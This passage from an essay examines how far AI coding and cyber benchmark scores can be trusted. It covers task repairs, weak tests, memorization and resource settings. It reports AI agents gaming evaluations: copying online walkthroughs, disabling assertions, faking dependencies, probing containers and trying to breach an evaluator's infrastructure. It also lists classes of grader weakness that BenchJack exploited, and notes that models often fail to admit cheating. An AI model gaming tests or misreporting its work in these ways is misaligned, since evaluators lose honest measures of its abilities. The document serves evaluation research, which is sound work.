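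### What happened when maintainers repaired the tasks

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, produced a repaired version, SWE-Bench Pro V2, with Reflection AI. To make it, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, or 66% in total. The table sorts these 480 tasks by their main defect. The last column shows which defects make correct solutions fail and which make tasks too easy, according to the paper.

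| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Fault in the grading setup or container | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

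Defects that lower scores account for 403 of the 480 tasks, and defects that raise them account for 56.

Dan and colleagues counted smaller faults than OpenAI did, which helps explain why their 66% is so much higher than OpenAI's 30%. In 223 of the repaired tasks they changed only grading files, often to stop the grader from running a project's entire test suite when a few tests would do. Running the entire suite could exhaust the memory or time limit and fail a correct patch, though not every time. Without those tasks the total is 257, or 35%, close to the 34% that OpenAI's engineers reached.

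In the last main round of repairs, AI auditors flagged 200 tasks. 23 engineers then spent 404 hours checking the flags, about two hours per task, and rejected those on 45 tasks. By contrast, when OpenAI's engineers reviewed the tasks its agents had flagged, "not broken" was never the most common verdict. These results don't establish how far to trust an AI auditor, but an unchecked count of flags could easily be a fifth too high.

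Some defects appeared only when a strong agent attempted the task. One AI auditor compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution, without running anything. Another examined failed attempts by four agent setups to check whether the agent or the task caused the failure. The second auditor found 39 defective tasks that the first had missed, because the tests had rejected a reasonable solution that nobody had anticipated.

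When the engineers repaired a task, they had to make the instruction state every behavior the hidden tests check, without revealing how the original developers implemented it. They did not loosen tests to fit an instruction, since that would change what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new instruction. The repair went into the release only if that solution passed.

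Scores on the affected tasks rose after the repairs. Under the old grader, 44 runs by Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 failed because the agent had edited a test-data file that the grader also needed to change. No runs failed for that reason after the repair. Dan and colleagues also tracked 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every agent setup failed 18 of them before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15.

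On the full set of 642 tasks, Opus 5 scores 99.4%, failing four. The lowest of the 11 systems tested scores 87.2%. The 99.4% is not a corrected version of an earlier score, because V2 repairs some tasks, discards others and closes the network, and Opus 5 is newer than the models behind most published SWE-Bench Pro results. Discarding tasks could have a large effect by itself. If Opus 5 had failed all 89 discarded tasks, its 638 passes would give 87.3% on the original 731.

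Ganhotra's proposed norm, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", would help here. Alongside the main score, a leaderboard would publish audit results, hidden requirements, leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score uses the same runs, so any difference between the scores comes entirely from the choice of tasks. Readers could then separate the effect of dropping bad tasks from the effects of rewriting instructions and closing the network.

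Terminal-Bench needed a similar repair for different faults. In version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine had broken because something they relied on from the internet, such as a software package, had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight gave agents too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions and tests disagreed. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

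Most of the agents the maintainers compared scored higher on the new version. The largest gain was 12.1%, for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, though it is unclear from the announcement whether that means percentage points or a relative increase. Several tasks that no agent had solved turned out to be solvable, and version 2.1 has no unsolved tasks. The nine tasks with outside dependencies are a particular problem for forecasters because they became harder over time without anyone editing them. A newer model tested on version 2.0 could therefore face a harder benchmark than an older model had.

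### Wrong solutions that pass

The evidence so far suggests that correcting grader errors usually raises strong agents' scores. But evaluators have searched much less thoroughly for wrong solutions that graders accepted. Failed attempts are obvious candidates for investigation, while finding a false acceptance means judging code that has already passed its tests.

AI auditors also seem worse than people at spotting weak tests. OpenAI's engineers chose low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but its agents did so in only 4.1%. If that holds elsewhere, audits run mostly by AI will find too few of the faults that raise scores, and scores corrected using those audits will still be too high.

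Weak tests can miss serious mistakes. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics* describes a patch that passed all its designated tests but broke a program's handling of an explicitly requested sort order. The key test used only the default order, so it never ran the broken code. Dan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which many patches that benchmarks had marked correct behaved differently from the reference fix.

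The checks on V2 were also better suited to finding false rejections than false acceptances. The blind reimplementation shows that a correct solution can pass. To check that wrong solutions fail, the maintainers confirmed that an empty patch fails every task, but even a very weak grader could reject an empty patch. Auditors looked for changes that no test exercised, and the engineers discarded 33 tasks with insufficient tests. But they added only one new check, so the release may still contain weak tests that the auditors missed.

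The correction formula can make this problem look smaller than it is, because faults that cluster in particular tasks can hide far more failures near the top of the scale than random ones can. Suppose the grader accepts 10% of wrong solutions at random and never rejects a correct one. An agent that scores 99% then has a true rate of 98.9%, because it made too few mistakes for many to slip through. Suppose instead that the weak tests are all in 10 of 100 tasks and accept anything, while the other 90 tasks have perfect graders. The agent could have failed all 10 and still scored 99%, with a true rate of 89%.

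Similar faults occur outside coding. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in 2025. The checklist's developers inspected existing benchmarks by hand and, as Wang and colleagues note, found that performance was overestimated by up to 100%. The average across benchmarks would be much lower.

### Graders that agents could fool

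Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that attacks benchmarks automatically. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, list the weaknesses, and build a submission that gets the highest possible score without solving any of the tasks. They tried it on ten well-known benchmarks and found 219 distinct flaws. On nine of the ten, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack got close to a perfect score.

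They group the flaws into eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs code that the agent controls.
- The agent's output can manipulate an AI judge.
- The grader accepts loosely matching text.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts results that the agent can alter.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

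The total of 219 flaws is a poor guide to how much damage they could do. Most affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Dozens of single-task flaws barely change the highest score an attacker can reach, while one flaw that affects every task can raise it to 100%.

The flaws were harder to fix than to find. After one round of repairs, the original attacks almost always failed, but BenchJack then searched for new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Wang and colleagues continued with four of the better-designed benchmarks, alternating attacks and repairs. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks remained vulnerable, and BenchJack could no longer find a working attack on WebArena or OSWorld, which test web browsing and desktop use. They concluded that some of the other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench,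 had weaknesses in their basic design, such as running the agent and the grader together.

None of this shows that the models on published leaderboards fooled their graders. BenchJack was told to look for an attack and studied the grading code to find one, whereas an agent in an ordinary evaluation is told to fix a bug and usually can't see how the grader works. The published scores are also evidence against widespread use of these attacks. An agent that exploited a flaw covering every task in SWE-Bench Pro would score about 100%, but GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%.

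That argument doesn't rule out occasional cheating, but V2 gives a rough measure of how often it happens. Gemini 3.8 Flash faked dependencies on three of the 642 tasks, or about 0.5%, and the fakes would have passed if Dan and colleagues had graded only in the agent's own container. According to BenchJack, the original benchmark had the same weakness on nearly every task. In this case, the share of tasks an agent could cheat on was about 200 times the share on which one was caught cheating. Other agents under other conditions may cheat more, particularly if a prompt or training rewards high scores above everything else.

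*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into an auditing method called HackDetect. An auditor has to establish that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. An agent that opens a hidden answer file and then ignores it has not inflated its score. A score can also be worthless when the agent has not cheated. In one case from the WildClawBench benchmark, an empty submission received full marks.

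For five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the score obtained through a shortcut with a score obtained without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the differences ranged from 0.447 to 1.00, with the largest coming from the empty submission. These differences are far larger than the corrections from repaired tasks, but they can't serve as an average. One came from a test that Shao and colleagues built themselves, in which exploiting the order of the variables in a dataset raised a method's score from 0.018 to 0.639. Two more came from EdgeBench, whose developers had caught the problems while building the benchmark. Shao and colleagues therefore present the five cases as evidence of how severe such flaws can be and make no claim from them about how common the flaws are.

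A forecaster who learns that a benchmark has an exploitable grader should widen the range around its scores, mostly downward, but keep the central estimate roughly where it was until someone has checked whether the agents exploited the grader.

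## Reading transcripts for cheating

Reviewers usually check whether agents cheated by reading their transcripts, which record every message a model wrote, every command it ran and every result it got back. They mark the passes that an agent didn't earn, and evaluators use those marks to compute a disqualified score. Published reviews differ widely on how many passes to remove. CAISI found that cheating had produced a pass in 0.1% to 4.8% of attempts, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating, while *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found signs of cheating in 37% of passes.

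### What the reviews found

CAISI's review, published in November 2025, covered transcripts from its earlier evaluations. An AI tool searched them, and people confirmed every case of successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, five models made about 2,500 attempts, and seven of their passes came from cheating. In two, OpenAI's o3 had looked up newer versions of the code it was supposed to fix. In the other five, o4-mini had written code that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the bug. In one case, it was supposed to stop an assertion (a built-in check) from failing under certain conditions, but disabled the assertion instead.

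Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions. The agent has to break into a system or analyze files to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors have often published walkthroughs of these puzzles. CAISI caught GPT-5 taking answers from the web three times and o3 once, or 0.3% of attempts. The highest cheating rate CAISI found, 4.8%, was on a private version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular software vulnerability. In one task, the intended exploit would have sent a server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader accepted this because it checked only the effect.

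Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) also audited Cybench in *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks*. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, 16 of the 464 passes in that audit (3.4%) came from agents that had searched for public walkthroughs or overwritten tests. Four models accounted for all 16.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts attempts to cheat, whether or not they work. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that all five models in its analysis had tried to cheat on its cyber tasks, which have rules about what an agent may do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates, each based on 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In one evaluation, where AISI had accidentally made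 the task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours and one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a particular test. Its auditors look for runs in which the agent put test questions into the training data or used a model the rules don't allow. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found 11 such runs out of 90 (12%). According to *To Train or To Game*, the benchmark replaces the score of each of these runs with that of the untrained model.

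Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode found the highest rate of cheating. They ran 22 models from seven developers once on each of 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks, with open internet access and tools for searching and fetching web pages. With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts, a raw score of 41.5%. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and 78 of the passes showed signs of cheating. Counting those 78 as failures lowers the score to 26.1%.

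The table sorts these results by what each review counted.

| Review and benchmark | Cheated passes, % of all attempts | Cheated passes, % of passes | Attempts with any cheating, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman, SWE-bench Verified | 0.3 | | |
| Hamin and Edelman, Cybench | 0.3 | | |
| Hamin and Edelman, CVE-Bench | 4.8 | | |
| Stein and colleagues, Cybench | | 3.4 | |
| AISI, its own cyber tasks | | | 7.8 to 14.1 |
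| PostTrainBench's auditors | | | 12.2 |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | 15.4 | 37.1 | 33.0 |

### Why the rates differ a hundredfold

Part of the gap comes from different denominators. CAISI divides by all attempts, including failures. Calculated the same way, Dreadnode's rate on Cybench is 15.4%, about 50 times CAISI's rate rather than 120 times.

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the rest partly to their method, which counts failed attempts to cheat and includes agents that hunt for the flag inside their own container. Neither feature explains much, because the 37.1% figure covers only passes, and 161 of the 167 attempts with signs of cheating involved a web search. They also suggest that other evaluators' rules against cheating had already prevented some of it. But CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its Cybench prompts did not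 tell models to avoid looking up flags or walkthroughs.

Newer models and better tools are more likely explanations. CAISI's agents reached the web through the command line or a Python script, while Dreadnode's were given a search tool. DeepSeek-R1-0528 is the only model in both Cybench reviews. Neither review found successful cheating by it, and it was the only model in Dreadnode's study that never tried to cheat. This fits the idea that newer models cheat more, but the evidence is weak. R1-0528 passed none of the 23 tasks when it had no instruction about cheating, so it may simply have been a poor agent.

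Newer models aren't necessarily more capable, though. AISI found no clear trend between cheating and capability, and thinks the details of a model's training matter a lot. Kouremetis and colleagues found no systematic relationship either. But NIST cites an experiment with impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so one that is better at finding loopholes will score higher on these benchmarks even if it is no more inclined to look for them.

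The reviews also differ in how much evidence they require. Dreadnode counted a search as cheating if it named the puzzle or the competition, even when the agent found no walkthrough. It would therefore count a pass as cheated even if the agent searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle by itself. This probably happened fairly often, because agents passed 47% of the attempts that showed signs of cheating, compared with 39% of those that didn't. If searches usually found the flag, the pass rate for attempts with signs of cheating would be close to 100%.

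The choice of tasks matters at least as much. CAISI used the same review tool on all three of its benchmarks and found a cheating rate about 16 times as high on CVE-Bench as on the other two, largely because several models exploited the same few tasks. On PostTrainBench, agents cheated in 8 of 14 runs on one test, the function-calling benchmark BFCL, and in 3 of 76 runs on the other five tests. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite METR's 2025 finding of reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general task suite and in more than 30% on research engineering tasks. A cheating rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same model and evaluator.

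Cutting off internet access removes the most common route to cheating but does not prevent all of it. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which Kouremetis and colleagues summarize, tested 13 models without internet access. The newest Claude models never cheated, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time.

### Telling models not to cheat

Dreadnode repeated its test with two other prompts. One added a short rule to solve the challenge legitimately, without searching for the flag or a solution. The other added a longer warning that listed the forbidden actions and said any of them would result in automatic failure. The share of attempts with any cheating fell from 33.0% without a rule to 18.6% with the short rule and 8.5% with the warning. Cheated passes fell from 78 without a rule to 30 with the short rule and 11 with the warning. The count of 30 covers only 21 models because another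 model barely attempted the tasks under the short rule.

These results help explain why Dreadnode's rates differ from AISI's. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 appear in both studies. In Dreadnode's study, they tried to cheat on an average of 41% of tasks without a rule, 20% with the short rule and 6% with the warning. AISI's tasks already come with rules, so its average of 12% for the same three models is about what one would expect.

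Prompts worked better against web searches than against other kinds of cheating. Attempts involving web searches fell from 161 in the unrestricted runs to 25 in the runs with the warning, but attempts that probed the container rose from 15 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the container began to do so. In seven attempts with the warning, the model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

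*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an abridged version of the study on the company's website, reports that four models cheated more after being told not to. The company's full paper treats these increases as noise, which is the safer reading because each model attempted each task only once per prompt. The paper estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks out of 23 by chance.

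Comparing runs under different instructions also gives a rough measure of how much cheating had inflated the scores. As agents cheated less, they earned more honest passes, with 132 without a rule and 174 with the warning. Based on how often results changed between prompts when no cheating occurred, chance would typically change a total of that size by about 10. The table shows the four models with the most cheated passes in the unrestricted runs, with all figures out of 23 tasks.

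| Model | All passes, no rule | Honest passes, no rule | Honest passes, short rule | Honest passes, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Opus 4.8's unrestricted score of 19 was about right as a measure of what the model could do, since it passed 20 tasks honestly with the short rule. Kouremetis and colleagues describe the score of 19 as inflated 2.4 times because only 8 of those passes were honest. But counting only those 8 gives a score that is far too low, as in the sealed coding runs.

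Across all 22 models, the pass rate with the warning was 36.6%, or 34.4% without the remaining cheated passes. If the models' pass rate without cheating lies between those two figures, cheating added 5 to 7 points to the raw score of 41.5%, whereas disqualification removes 15 points. On this estimate, the models could have legitimately solved between 54% and 68% of the tasks they had cheated on, a little less than the two-thirds to three-quarters in the coding experiments.

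This estimate is rough because a prompt can't block cheating the way a sealed container can. Some cheating continued, and a threatening prompt may also reduce models' use of legitimate methods. Opus 4.8 had six fewer honest passes with the warning than with the short rule, more than the difference of four that Kouremetis and colleagues would attribute to chance. Across the 21 models they tested with all three prompts, the warning produced almost as many honest passes as the short rule (173 against 174) and far fewer cheated ones (8 against 30). An evaluator who can't close the network gets most of the benefit from a clear rule, but still has to read the transcripts.

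### Answers supplied by the harness

On a public leaderboard, some of the answers behind a score can also come from the agent's harness. The submitter usually writes the harness and can put answers in it deliberately or by accident. Terminal-Bench's maintainers call it "reward hacking" when a model exploits a loophole, most often by finding a solution online. They reserve "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about specific tasks.

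OpenBlock, the developer of an agent called OB-1, changed the time limits in one submission and said it hadn't known this was against the rules. It also stored encrypted solutions in the agent's program and later apologized publicly for doing so. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's test folder as part of its setup, which the company called an accident. The maintainers removed OB-1 over the stored solutions. They also removed Pilot but invited QuantFlow to resubmit.

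ForgeCode's agent is harder to classify. It begins each task by writing a file of notes for itself, and in several runs it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The harness made this possible, but the agent found the answer during the run. The maintainers treated this as reward hacking, scored those runs zero, and kept the rest of the submission.

A model that looks up answers by itself may do the same in other harnesses, which is a reason to trust its scores there less. Answers stored in a harness, however, are evidence about the company that built it. A forecaster should drop that entry and use the same model's score from another harness, rather than treat the removed submission as a score of zero. The risk is greatest for forecasts built on the best score at each date, since a harness that contains the answers is likely to be near the top of the leaderboard.

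Terminal-Bench's maintainers responded to these cases with new rules for the version 2.0 leaderboard. Submitters must provide a transcript of every passing run, and an AI judge reads all of them. The maintainers give a pass obtained by reward hacking a score of zero, and they remove the whole submission if the submitter cheated. Submitters can dispute a finding, and the maintainers plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their runs before submitting them. These rules should catch an agent that openly downloads a solution. They may be less effective against encrypted answers, because the transcript could show only an agent going straight to the right solution. For such cases, the maintainers also rely on automatic configuration checks and tips from the community.

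### What reviewers miss and over-count

Transcript reviews miss some cheating because transcripts are long. Dreadnode's transcripts averaged 111 messages per task, and its AI judge became less reliable above about 100. For example, it overlooked a search for flag files at step 200. Kouremetis and colleagues therefore added a program that searched every transcript for suspicious commands and phrases. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reconsidered the case, and a person reviewed any that remained unresolved. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models tested, and it had the lowest cheating rate of any model except R1-0528. That may be a coincidence, and the automatic search and human review limit the effect of any bias, but using a judge that wasn't being tested would have removed the doubt.

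Reviewers can't find evidence that never entered the transcript. Shi and colleagues built a tool that detects cheating from an agent's record, and compared its results with the PostTrainBench auditors' rulings. It flagged 10 of the 11 cheating runs and missed the other because the script that built the training data wasn't in the record.

A model's own account isn't a reliable substitute for checking what it did. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the cheating action, because it sets how much to write at each step. Thaman's figures, in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), are more encouraging, with an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes.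 A reviewer who read only the reasoning would still have little evidence of cheating in the other 28%.

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had tried to fool a cyber benchmark's scorer (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Reviews also mistake honest work for cheating, especially on cyber tasks. Reading a flag file is cheating if the agent does it in its own container, but it can be the correct final step if the agent has broken into the target server and reads the file there. CAISI found that its AI reviewers made fewer false accusations when they could compare the agent's work with the intended solution. Examples of what to flag and what to ignore also helped, as did combining several reviewers' verdicts.

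Clearer rules also reduced false accusations. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about the vulnerability. But it thought they could reasonably download the target's source code, as a human researcher would, so it rewrote the rule to allow this.

Careful reviewers will disagree where the definition of cheating is broad. Shi and colleagues' tool flagged 23 of PostTrainBench's 91 runs, about twice as many as the auditors did. Its rules also cover practices such as rerunning the same training recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result. This inflates the score, but many people would sooner call it poor statistics than cheating. Removing the whole run would be a much larger correction than subtracting the few points gained by luck.

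Before applying any of these corrections, a forecaster needs to know whether someone has already made them. AISI checks transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the results, so subtracting its 8% to 14% attempt rates from those scores would be a mistake. By contrast, Kouremetis and colleagues found no mention of a cheating audit for developers' own cyber results in the launch reports of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.7 excludes cheated runs from its coding scores but doesn't apply the same check to its cyber scores, so two scores in the same report can need different treatment.

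## Unseen tasks, test settings and repeated runs

Task audits and transcript reviews can easily miss the effects of memorized answers, test settings and luck. To measure these effects, evaluators have to vary the tasks or settings, or repeat the run, and see how much the score changes.

### What models remember

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified partly because of faulty tests and partly because models could reproduce details of the tasks from memory. To check for this, it gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and reference fix, and 15 turns to get those details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Gemini wrote out the Django username fix, including the right line numbers, from the task's ID alone. The same probing of SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and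 no model produced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI gave examples but no overall rate, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts split each bug report into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, without any of the project's code. After each piece, they checked whether the model had produced anything about the real fix that the prompt hadn't revealed. Every model showed clear signs of having seen more than 65% of the Verified tasks, and on more than 18% every model recalled actual lines of the fix or details of the hidden tests.

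The 65% figure far overstates how much scores are inflated, because a model can remember something about a task and still fail it. GPT 5.1 passed only 44.6% of the tasks in the same study, so it must have failed at least 20% of the benchmark's tasks despite partly remembering them. It would often have recalled only a file name or the general idea of the fix. A model can also pass a task that it remembers but could have solved anyway, as most agents that copied fixes could. The inflation is the share of tasks passed with the help of memory, multiplied by the chance that the model would otherwise have failed them, and a recall test measures neither.

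Recall tests can also exaggerate the difference between old and new tasks. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 and 3.7 only the text of each bug report and asked which files the fix had changed. The models named every file for about 64% of Verified tasks, but for only 8% to 19% of tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of newer bugs. Part of that gap probably arises because fixes in Verified touch fewer files. The models named at least one correct file for 71% to 73% of Verified tasks and 30% to 39% of the newer ones, and this roughly twofold difference is still hard to explain without memory.

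Scores on SWE-bench Verified have also risen high enough to be suspicious. Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Opus 5 at 97.0% in September 2026. With only 15 failures, Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged seriously faulty. It may have guessed what the tests checked for or found the fixes during the run, but memorization is an obvious explanation.

### Disguising familiar code

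Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the inflation itself by disguising the projects. They reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered code within files, and rewrote the code around each bug without changing what it did. They left the bug and the tests unchanged. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost 14.4 points, but it ran only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. Renaming caused most of the drop. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

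Strange names may make any project harder to work on. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, and the model's score stayed at 17.27%. But that score is only 19 tasks. If the model had lost the same proportion of its passes as it did on Verified, it would have lost four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, since it rose by 8% on the new tasks and by 76% on Verified.

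Even so, the drops of 6 to 11 points are only a rough measure of memorized fixes. Some of the loss reflects useful knowledge, because a model familiar with Django would keep that advantage when working on Django for a real user. The drops may also miss some memorization, since a model may still recognize a famous bug after it has been disguised.

*BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the top ten Verified submissions without the tasks it judged contaminated. The scores fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms, or about 9 points for an agent that scores 75%. The relative drop was over 20% for all ten on tasks that would take a person one to four hours, and under 10% on shorter tasks. Memorization therefore seems to matter most on the hard tasks, which separate the leading models. On another benchmark, Multi-SWE-bench, the largest drop was 55.9%.

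*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes MaxxBench, a test that slightly changes the requirements or starting code of familiar tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% with these changes. The same paper reports signs that newer models recall hidden test rules from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which came out only in August 2026. A new benchmark may therefore stay uncontaminated for only a few months.

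### Comparisons with fresh tasks

Models can't have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when their training ended. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline that continually collects such bugs from GitHub. They ran several models on SWE-bench Verified and on new tasks from March and April 2025, using the same simple harness and five runs per model. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) made a similar comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness, using 1,319 tasks from 2024 and early 2025.

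| Model and source | Verified (%) | Newer tasks (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Chen and colleagues | 46.8 | 17.3 | 29.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *SWE-bench Goes Live!* | 43.2 | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, Badertdinov and colleagues | 39.7 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226, Badertdinov and colleagues | 35.2 | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Badertdinov and colleagues | 18.1 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
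| Qwen2.5-72B, Badertdinov and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

I doubt that contamination explains most of these gaps. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell 11 points when the code was disguised, but almost 30 points when the tasks were new. The new tasks also seem harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but under 10% of those whose fix changed more than 100 lines or at least three files. Verified has far more small fixes, and about a third of its tasks need only one or two changed lines.

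If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had mostly been remembering individual fixes, it should have done worse on bugs reported after its training data ended (November 2024, according to Prathifkumar and colleagues). Its success rate dipped slightly at the end of 2024 and then recovered in early 2025. Remembered fixes could still have inflated scores on Verified, because people have copied and discussed its tasks far more than ordinary bugs. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can rediscover published research findings, also found no consistent advantage on older work after accounting for difficulty. It had only 40 tasks and wide margins of error, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

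Automatically collected tasks may also be less fair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were sound, and its predictions matched human reviewers' judgments only 67% of the time. Any bad tests it misses will reject correct solutions and make the score on fresh tasks too low.

Comparing two models on both sets of tasks partly avoids this problem, because harder tasks and faulty tests affect both models. DeepSeek's March 2025 version led its December 2024 version by 4.5 points on Verified but trailed it by 0.6 points on the fresh tasks. Chance could explain part of that reversal, but a forecaster who saw only the Verified scores would have recorded an improvement that did not appear on the fresh tasks.

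In the best-known comparison of this kind, leading models scored about 23% on SWE-Bench Pro at its release, when comparable models were scoring above 70% on Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the contrast as striking but notes that some of it reflects Pro's longer, harder tasks. Difficulty alone could produce a gap of that size. Pro's reference fixes are much larger than Verified's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate fell by around 40 points from small to large fixes on SWE-bench-Live. Anyone who attributes the whole 47-point gap to contamination will discount Verified scores far too heavily.

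### Memory, time limits and attempts

Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and computing power, keeping the harness and tasks the same. In the strictest setting, a container crashed as soon as it exceeded the amount recommended for its task. The loosest setting had no limit, and the model scored 6 points higher than in the strictest.

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score barely moved, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising it further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but increased the score by almost 4, because agents could now install large packages and run memory-intensive test suites, which made some tasks easier. SWE-bench was less sensitive, with five times the memory adding 1.54 points over 227 tasks run ten times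 each. Anthropic advises skepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the two setups are known to match.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with spare resources, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the results. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely run out of time. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because all the latest models solved them every time. Removing two such tasks from a set of 74 lowers an unchanged model's score from 50% to 48.6%.

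Time limits had affected scores before. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a summary of Anthropic's published results for Mythos Preview, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% under the standard limits. With four-hour limits and the repaired tasks of version 2.1, it scored 75.3%. Because the limits and the tasks changed together, we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the extra time. OpenAI had already reported 75.1% for the same model using its own specialized harness. Limits measured in minutes also penalize a model that runs on a slow server, even if it needs no more steps than its rivals.

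Extra time doesn't always change the ranking. OpenBlock submitted OB-1 with a limit of 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks permitted only five. OB-1 returned to first place after a rerun with the correct limits, according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025).

Reasoning effort has similarly uneven effects. On the SWE-rebench leaderboard, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled its score at high effort, whereas GPT-5 did worse at high effort than at medium. Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's high-effort score only from 36.3% to 38.3%. In February 2026, the leaderboard dropped its step limit and began giving agents the names of functions that some tests call, so scores from before and after that month aren't directly comparable.

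The number of attempts can matter more than any of these settings. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding model DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified ten times. It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts per task, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. All three figures are legitimate, but a developer who presents 52.9% as an ordinary pass rate adds 18 points to the score.

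### Launch tables that mix settings

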